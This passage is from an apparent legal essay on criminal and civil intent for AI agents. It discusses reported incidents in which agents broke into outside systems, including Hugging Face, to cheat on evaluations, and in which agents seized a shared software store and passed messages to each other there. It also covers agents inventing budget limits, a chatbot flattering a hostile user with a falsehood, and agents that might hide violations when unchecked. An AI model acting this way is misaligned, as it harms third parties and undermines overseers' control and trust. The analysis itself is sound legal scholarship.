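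Some lawyers have looked to the offence of reckless damage. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest that it could apply to a company that deliberately turns off safeguards while leaving its system connected to outside networks. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, also thinks the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). But recklessness in this offence covers only the damage, so the prosecutor would still have to prove that the company intended the intrusion. A victim who sues under the Act would also have to prove this intent, because the right to sue depends on a violation of the Act.

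### Who accesses a computer when an agent does?

A dispute about online shopping has produced one answer to the question of who accesses a computer. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser agent that can shop on Amazon for its users, and Amazon wanted it to stop. In March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to stop deploying the agent for that purpose (Wu 2026). Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA* says the question on appeal to the Ninth Circuit was whether Perplexity commits a hacking crime by continuing to serve Amazon's customers after Amazon has told it to stay away.

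The court held that, on the facts before it, the user, not the AI tool, accesses the website. Ropes & Gray (2026) note that the result may depend on how a system works, particularly whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the site. In 2016 the same court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept collecting its users' data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A company can therefore still be liable for access that its users wanted if the company itself gains that access.

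In the shopping case, a customer had asked the agent to visit the website, but in July no customer asked for anything, and no user's device communicated with Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so if the law treats anyone as having accessed those computers, OpenAI is the obvious candidate. That would settle whose act it was but not whether it was intentional, because a person can act without intent, as a sleepwalker does when he enters a neighbour's house.

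### The case for and against the company's intent

Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, accepts that an agent may be acting intentionally but thinks its intent would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that nothing indicates the companies directed their agents into anyone else's network. Leonard Bailey, who once ran the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it now stands.

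At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, invited people to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident. The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment" that contained the defendant's own confession.

Ohm's substitution of a human employee is a good way to see that the agents' records contain the mental states a prosecutor looks for. But it also supplies a legal link to the company that the agents lack. American courts attribute an employee's intent to the company when the employee commits a crime at work partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent is not an employee, and no court has extended that rule to one. Even with a human, the company could dispute that the crime was for its benefit, since an employee who broke into Hugging Face to cheat on OpenAI's own test would be deceiving OpenAI. A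 prosecutor would answer that the employee was trying to produce a good result on a project the company had assigned, and courts interpret benefit generously.

Substituting a human employee for the model gives a different answer in a second incident. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during its own tests. Cohen and colleagues report that a configuration error had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. An employee given the same assurance would have believed he was attacking a simulated company. He would have the kind of defence Morissette had for taking the bomb casings, because he made the same entry as the imaginary OpenAI employee without knowing it was unauthorised.

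The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a rogue agent may lack malicious intent and simply be pursuing its assigned goal by methods that go too far. That describes the July agents fairly well, but it would not excuse a human. A person who breaks in to pass an exam still does so on purpose, and the basic hacking offence does not require malice.

Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, would look for the mental state in the company instead. He told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could claim ignorance. In his view, after a second, third or fourth incident, a further incident would be "at a minimum knowing".

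His argument needs to specify what the company knew. Knowing that an agent is capable of a break-in differs from knowing that one will happen, but a large test can close much of that gap. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would break into an outside system, and a company that has measured this rate launches 50,000 agents that act independently. The chance of at least one break-in is

1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.993

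The company could then be practically certain that some agent will do it, while being almost as certain that any particular agent will not.

Courts have been wary of treating statistical certainty as intent. A manufacturer may be sure that a few of its million cars will kill someone, but the commentary to the Restatement (Third) of Torts would limit the substantial-certainty test to harm to a particular victim or a small class of people in one place. The hacking statute is a further obstacle, because Congress changed the mental state for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986, and a Senate committee explained that the access had to be the person's "conscious objective". Kajunju's argument is therefore much stronger for recklessness than for the intention that the Act requires. A judge could still find intent by using the broader definition in the Third Circuit's jury instructions,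 which counts practical certainty as intent.

A prosecutor would find evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew in early July more useful than the number of incidents across the industry. By 26 June agents had taken administrator control of the shared software store, and some were already leaving each other messages there. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused several evaluations, investigated, replaced the store with a fresh copy and approved new experiments on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were using the new store to communicate. This sequence shows that OpenAI knew its agents had broken into its own systems, which makes a charge of recklessness more plausible, but it does not show that anyone expected an attack on another company.

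Wijk and colleagues agreed to answer seven questions about the models, their instructions and the agents' behaviour, but none about what OpenAI's staff had known. A court could investigate what staff knew by ordering the company to produce emails and questioning its engineers under oath. Unless the law changed, the agents' reasoning would matter mainly as evidence of what the engineers could have read. Cohen and colleagues note that OpenAI identified its own models as responsible only days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. If so, that counts against any suggestion that staff had watched the attack and let it continue.

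A victim can also sue for negligence without proving knowledge or intent. Aaron Rieke, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, told a panel in October that such a claim requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions and an injury caused by that failure. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," he said, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panel*. Other participants warned against assigning criminal intent to a developer merely because its agent acted unlawfully.

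Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) lists an Australian government website containing health information among the places rogue agents have attacked. Under the Australian Criminal Code, unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence only if the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Prosecutors could also try to prove a company's intention through the Code's corporate-culture provisions, which are still untested. A company that repeatedly restarted tests after its agents had escaped would be a natural case for those provisions.

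### The mental states in the Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would set separate rules for the operators who run agents and the developers who build them. The trade publication MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises the mental states as follows.

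| Defendant | What the defendant must know | What else makes the defendant liable |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | That it is running the agent | The agent "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking |
| Developer | That the agent can hack, or facts that give reason to know it | Failure to put reasonable safeguards in place |

Neither rule would require anyone to intend the access, so the bill would remove the obstacle that Raj and Bailey describe.

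That summary of the operator rule does not make clear whose recklessness counts. Read literally, it describes a reckless agent. A court would then have to decide whether the agent consciously disregarded a substantial risk, and chains of thought like those from July would become central evidence. If the recklessness is the operator's, the court would look at test reports, warnings and the decision to deploy. Hawley's account supports the second reading. He wrote in the *Washington Post* that the bill would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

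Under the developer rule, a developer could commit a crime through negligence alone, because "reason to know" and reasonable safeguards are both objective standards. The knowledge requirement would also exclude very few advanced developers. A company that tests its models on ExploitGym to find out how well they can hack could hardly deny knowing that they can. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. A company that never tested its models might still have had reason to know they could hack, so companies would have less incentive to avoid testing.

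The agent's reasons would make no difference under the developer rule. The developer would face the same liability whether the agent broke in by mistake or to cheat on a test. The bill resembles the SEC's awareness rule for insider trading in this respect, though it also covers what a developer should have known.

Officials in the Trump administration have described a narrower target. An executive order of June 2026 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to access computers illegally, according to Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management*. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models intending to commit a crime. That standard requires purpose, so it would clearly exclude OpenAI. As of 24 September, the FBI had not announced an investigation into any of the incidents.

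Companies are trying to assign responsibility by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest providers has updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause may determine who pays for the damage, but it could not transfer criminal guilt from a developer that failed to provide safeguards to a customer that merely ran the agent.

The bill was still pending when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and may find some Republican support for regulating AI, although Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January, it will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and could specify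 whose recklessness they mean.

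## Proposals to ascribe intent to AI systems or to do without it

The Hawley–Murphy bill leaves unclear whether an AI agent can be reckless. Many other laws also depend on a state of mind, and AI systems may not have one. Some legal scholars would instead ask whether the people behind the system took reasonable care. Others would let courts treat a system's conduct as intentional where that serves the purpose of a particular law. A third proposal is to build agents that obey the law themselves, including laws that depend on what someone knew or intended.

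### One false sentence, produced in three ways

American defamation law is a hard case for all these proposals. Since the Supreme Court decided *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, an elected official who sues over a false statement about her official conduct has had to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Neither carelessness nor spite is enough. The Court later extended the rule to other public figures.

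Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a senator has a criminal record. The chatbot answers that a jury convicted her of taking bribes in 2019, when in fact the jury acquitted her. The user posts the answer online. The table gives three ways the chatbot might have come to write the answer.

| Version | In the chatbot's context | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Nothing about the trial | It produced a plausible sentence that was false |
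| Doubtful source | An anonymous blog post | Its chain of thought called the blog unreliable, but it stated the claim as fact |
| Contradiction | The court record of her acquittal | The user had said he hated her, and it gave the answer he seemed to want |

If a reporter had written the sentence, each version would be strong evidence of actual malice. That includes the invention, because a reporter who makes up a conviction knows that he made it up. A language model may produce a false sentence in much the same way as a true one, without registering the difference, so the same inference can fail for a chatbot.

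### Judging the people behind the system

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that current AI systems do not have intentions in the way that people do. If liability depended on intention, a company could escape it by giving an employee's work to a program. The paper proposes two remedies, both already familiar to lawyers. First, courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Second, where a human's liability would depend on purpose, knowledge or recklessness, courts should require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and deploy the program. Where the law already holds a human to a stricter standard than reasonable care, such as the high duty of a trustee, the company should meet that standard too.

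The presumption is close to the one the House of Lords applied to Jim Smith, who drove off with a policeman clinging to his car. Smith's judge had sentenced him to death based on a presumed intention, and Parliament later abolished that rule. Ayres and Balkin answer that the best reason for asking what someone actually thought is to protect human liberty. They quote Justice Kagan's explanation in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, that people who fear legal error may censor themselves. A program has no liberty to lose, cannot be punished as Smith was, and does not censor itself for fear of a lawsuit.

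Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether a chatbot acted with actual malice. They compare it to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a journalist investigates before publishing and a language model does not. (That contrast has weakened since 2024, as many chatbots now search for sources before they answer.) The senator would have to show that the company took too little care in choosing its training material, testing the chatbot, filtering its answers or fixing known problems. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes would not excuse a careless design.

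The user's state of mind would still count. Someone who wrote a prompt to get damaging material about the senator, true or not, would have acted with actual malice. Anyone else would have to take reasonable steps to check the answer before publishing it.

As a result, the senator could win against the chatbot's developer by proving negligence, but would have to prove actual malice against a newspaper that printed the same sentence. This difference may harm readers, because the developer fears a lawsuit and an easy precaution is to make the chatbot refuse all questions about politicians' criminal records. Ayres and Balkin reply that a malicious speaker gets no protection merely because people wanted to hear him. That is true, but the refusals would also block accurate answers. A better reply is that their standard requires only reasonable care, so the developer would not have to prevent every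 false statement.

Critics can also object that an objective standard ignores the difference between accident and intent. In all three versions of the senator's case, the court would ask only whether the developer took reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin can answer that the difference still applies to the humans involved, since a user who sets out to smear the senator does so on purpose. This answer is persuasive for deciding who should pay, but it is less help to an engineer, because the versions need different repairs. Making the chatbot search for sources might prevent the invention, but it would not prevent the contradiction, where the chatbot already had the court record.

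Ayres and Balkin point to a 2023 Senate bill on AI in finance that took a similar approach. It would have removed the mental element from securities violations and made people liable for a violation unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Under such a law, a firm that deployed Byrd's unrestricted trading agent could not defend itself by saying that nobody intended to cancel the orders.

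Another objection is that holding humans liable will not control agents that humans barely supervise. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant in 2030 that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and consults other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. No human chose to use that network, and nobody can work out which agent did.

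Arbel and his co-authors propose "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own and AI agents would run. Each would hold money and computing power that a court could take away, which would give the agents something to lose. This would not make the agents act for better reasons, and the authors expect such a corporation to obey the law "even if none of the AIs managing it care inherently about lawfulness". An agent that obeys only to protect its resources also has a reason to hide its violations.

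### Intent as something courts assign

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that it matters little whether an AI system really has intentions. In their view, judges have always used intent as a tool for deciding who is bound, who is to blame and who should bear a risk. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed a paper selling his farm and later said it had been a joke. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds.

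Gervais and Nay would therefore ask whether treating a system's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of the law in question, which could be true in a civil claim but not in a criminal trial. They would not ascribe a guilty mind to the AI system, because nobody can punish it in a morally meaningful way. They would have prosecutors ask whether the people who deployed it consciously disregarded a serious risk. They disagree with Ayres and Balkin less than it may seem, since both pairs would sometimes ascribe intentions to programs and both would hold people responsible.

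Gervais and Nay list five factors that favour treating conduct as intentional. The last column of the table applies them to the senator's case.

| Factor | Points towards intent when | The chatbot and the senator |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system chooses its own means | Weak, if it answered one question |
| Goal persistence | It adapts to obstacles and keeps going | Stronger if it defends the claim when the user doubts it |
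| Inducement of reliance | Its design encourages people to trust it | Strong if the developer presents it as an authority |
| Opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why it acted | Often strong |
| Deployment context | The field is high-risk or the users are vulnerable | Stronger in a service for voters |

Of the factors, only autonomy and persistence describe how the system acts. Opacity strengthens the case for intent when nobody can tell why the system did what it did. That is defensible as a rule about who should bear the consequences of not knowing, since the company chose to deploy something it can't explain, but it ascribes an intention to the system without evidence that it had one. The factors would also give much the same result for all three versions, because most of them describe the system and its setting, whereas actual malice depends on what the publisher knew about one sentence.

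Gervais and Nay report two experiments to support the factors of autonomy and persistence. In the first, they asked an agent to build a small web service with a login system, then introduced failures such as missing software and corrupted settings. Across fifty trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. It succeeded more often when all the failures occurred at once than when they were mild, apparently because it abandoned its first approach and tried something new.

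In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions. They reached agreement every time, and regularly claimed budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. This is closer to the senator's case, because the agents made false statements that helped them towards a goal. The evidence would be stronger if Gervais and Nay had also run negotiations in which a false budget limit brought no advantage. If the agents still invented one, they may have been filling in the details of a role.

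An AI programming tool, Claude Code, built and ran both experiments and made the preliminary evaluation, with little human direction. Gervais and Nay treat this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a reason for caution, because one AI system was evaluating how purposeful others were. Persistence is also easy to produce, since a simple program that works through a fixed list of alternatives would never change its goal either.

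### Looking through the system to its makers

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use similar evidence to identify the people at fault. They imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction, the developer supplied a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents.

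Mukherjee and Chang would have courts treat what an AI system pursues as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for care. The court would then draw a diagram of how developers, deployers, users and AI systems affected one another, and divide the fault among the humans. They call this a "permeable" legal fiction because it lets a court see the human choices behind the machine, whereas a corporation can shield the people behind it.

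In one of their examples, a developer designs a reward function to get around copyright protection, which would be direct evidence that the developer intended infringement. In the senator's case, a court might find that the developer had rewarded answers users liked, whether or not they were true. That would help explain the contradiction and might show that the developer was reckless about the truth. But a reward is weaker evidence of the trained system's aims than of the developer's, as the first CoinRun agent showed. The framework is therefore more useful to a court judging a developer's intent than to an engineer trying to work out what an agent is aiming at.

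Both approaches are open to the objection that they help developers shift blame. If a court finds that a chatbot acted intentionally, the developer may blame the chatbot and deny that anyone at the company was at fault. Gervais and Nay reply that the law would attribute the chatbot's actions to the company, as it does when an employer has to pay for what an employee did. They cite *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a federal appeals court treated the choices of a recommendation algorithm as TikTok's own expressive conduct. They argue that blame is more likely to disappear if courts treat an AI system's behaviour as legally irrelevant, since each human involved can then point to the system's autonomy. They also oppose making AI systems legal persons. Mukherjee and Chang cite the same worry, that an AI "person" without assets would absorb the blame and pay nothing.

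The reply works well for civil claims in which a company is liable for its agents' acts regardless of what it knew, but less well for actual malice. In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's files contained stories that contradicted the advertisement it had printed. The Supreme Court held that this did not establish knowledge, because the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to have the required state of mind. When a chatbot publishes a sentence, no person fills that role. A judge could consider the chatbot's state instead, but would then need a way to establish it.

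### A score for intentional behaviour

A measurement of how intentionally a system behaves might seem to meet that need. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose one called the Functional Intentionality Test. Evaluators would set the system planning problems and tasks with several steps, interrupt it, and score it from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

- purpose (P), whether it works towards a stable objective
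- foresight (F), whether it anticipates consequences
- volition (V), whether it starts actions that nobody prompted
- temporal commitment (T), whether it keeps to a plan over time and through interruptions
- coherence (C), whether its steps fit its ends

The overall score is the average:

score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

A score below 1 puts the system at level 0. Level 1 begins at 1.0, level 2 at 2.0, level 3 at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. Systems at higher levels would need closer oversight, such as human approval for important actions. A developer could lower a system's level by limiting its memory, planning or freedom to act unprompted.

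Chiappetta and Mahari have so far only estimated one score, about 3.0 for a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts. They describe the test as a proposal that still needs validation, and acknowledge that systems might behave differently under evaluation and that human scorers might disagree. If one scorer gave the assistant one point less on one dimension, its score would fall to 2.8 and its level from 3 to 2.

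The average can also hide a low score on the dimension that a court cares about. A system that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on every other dimension would average 3.2 and reach level 3. Chiappetta and Mahari do suggest looking at the separate scores when choosing safeguards, which reduces this problem.

Better scoring would not be enough, however, because the test measures how far a system generally behaves like an intentional actor. It does not identify what the system intended on a given occasion, which Ward and colleagues try to do with their formal definitions. An agent that deletes expired logs to follow a retention rule could get the same score as one that deletes them to hide its mistakes. A chatbot that answers a single question would probably score low on volition and temporal commitment, whether it invented the senator's conviction or contradicted the court record. A developer could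 use the score to decide how closely to watch a system, but would not learn from it which reasons to watch for.

### Agents with legal duties of their own

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that the law should require AI agents in high-stakes settings to refuse to act illegally, even when their users order it. They are especially concerned about agents that work for governments, because legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits afterwards. Under their proposal, an agent would have legal duties but would not need rights. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, they write, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

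Many of the laws such an agent would have to follow contain mental elements. O'Keefe and his co-authors first question whether this is a problem. They suggest that an intention may largely consist of a plan or disposition to do what furthers an end and avoid what frustrates it, which an agent could have without feeling anything.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence for an AI agent's mental state, including its instructions, its training, its chain of thought and, in future, what researchers can learn from its internal workings. Judges or jurors could weigh this evidence together, as Diamantis has proposed for companies. O'Keefe and colleagues warn against treating a chain of thought without guilty thoughts as proof of innocence. They also suggest a simpler rule, under which an agent "knows" any information that someone gives it during a run, and perhaps anything that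 appears often in its training data.

Their last suggestion is to remove the mental element. Their example is the business offence of making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property, which requires the person to know that the statement is false or to be reckless about whether it is. An agent that never makes false statements when trying to obtain property cannot break this law, so nobody needs to examine its state of mind. A milder version would find a breach only if a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. They are not confident that any one of these approaches is best.

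The table shows how three of them would apply to the chatbot's statement about the senator.

| Version | All the evidence weighed together | Information supplied counts as knowledge | No mental element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Probably no actual malice | No knowledge, unless training data counts | Breach |
| Doubtful source | Probably reckless | Knew of the claim, not that it was false | Breach |
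| Contradiction | Probably knew | Knew | Breach |

Weighing all the evidence preserves the distinction that the law of actual malice draws. The simpler rule is too broad. Under it, the invention would count as a knowing falsehood if newspapers had covered the acquittal widely, because the chatbot's training data would then mention it many times. The Supreme Court rejected much the same reasoning in *Sullivan*, where the newspaper had stories in its own files that contradicted what it printed. Even a court record in the chatbot's context may have had no effect on its answer.

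Removing the mental element would do little harm in the business example, because an agent can usually pursue a sale without risking a false statement. It would do more harm in the senator's case, because a chatbot that must never say anything false about public figures can comply reliably only by saying very little about them. The Court adopted the actual malice rule to prevent that kind of silence.

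The most serious difficulty with keeping the mental element is that someone has to test the agent's own state. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that many cases will be obvious. If an agent repeatedly tries to persuade a vulnerable person to send money to its user, few people would deny that it intends to get the money. This reply works well for purposes that an agent pursues over many steps, but poorly for knowledge when the only evidence is a single false sentence.

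Another reply is that a chatbot can follow the rule "do not state as fact what you have grounds to doubt" by using its own estimate of whether a claim is true, even if nobody else can read that estimate. An auditor can check compliance without reading it, by comparing a sample of the chatbot's answers with the sources it had. But the rule protects the senator only if the chatbot's estimates are fairly accurate and affect what it writes.

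It is also not entirely clear whether O'Keefe and colleagues require agents to have any particular reason for obeying the law. They say agents should have a strong motivation to obey it, but they also describe following the law as a behaviour that engineers can produce in more than one way. An agent that values lawfulness and one that only expects someone to check its work will behave alike until the second concludes that nobody is checking.

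### What a developer could require

Ayres and Balkin's standard of care is probably the easiest of these proposals to apply, but it governs the developer's conduct, not the agent's reasons. Gervais and Nay's factors help a court decide when to hold people responsible for what a system did. Only *Law-Following AI* offers a developer the beginnings of a usable requirement on reasons, because it places the duty on the agent and takes the mental element seriously. The developer would still have to replace the paper's broad kinds of evidence with a narrower test.

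The developer could require that a user's opinion of a person never change what the chatbot states as fact about that person. A tester would run the chatbot 2,000 times, each time giving it the record of the senator's acquittal. In half of the runs the user says that he hates her, and in the rest he says nothing about her. If the chatbot reports a conviction in 12 per cent of the hostile runs and 1 per cent of the others, the user's hostility is affecting its answers and it has failed the test. The tester does not have to decide whether the chatbot "knew" that the statement was false. The tester should also try users who admire a politician whom a jury did convict, in case the chatbot also distorts facts in favour of people the user likes.

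The chatbot could pass this test and still invent convictions, because it can invent one without an improper reason. To prevent this, the developer needs a rule about care, such as a ban on reporting a conviction without a reliable source. The same rule would cover the anonymous blog post.
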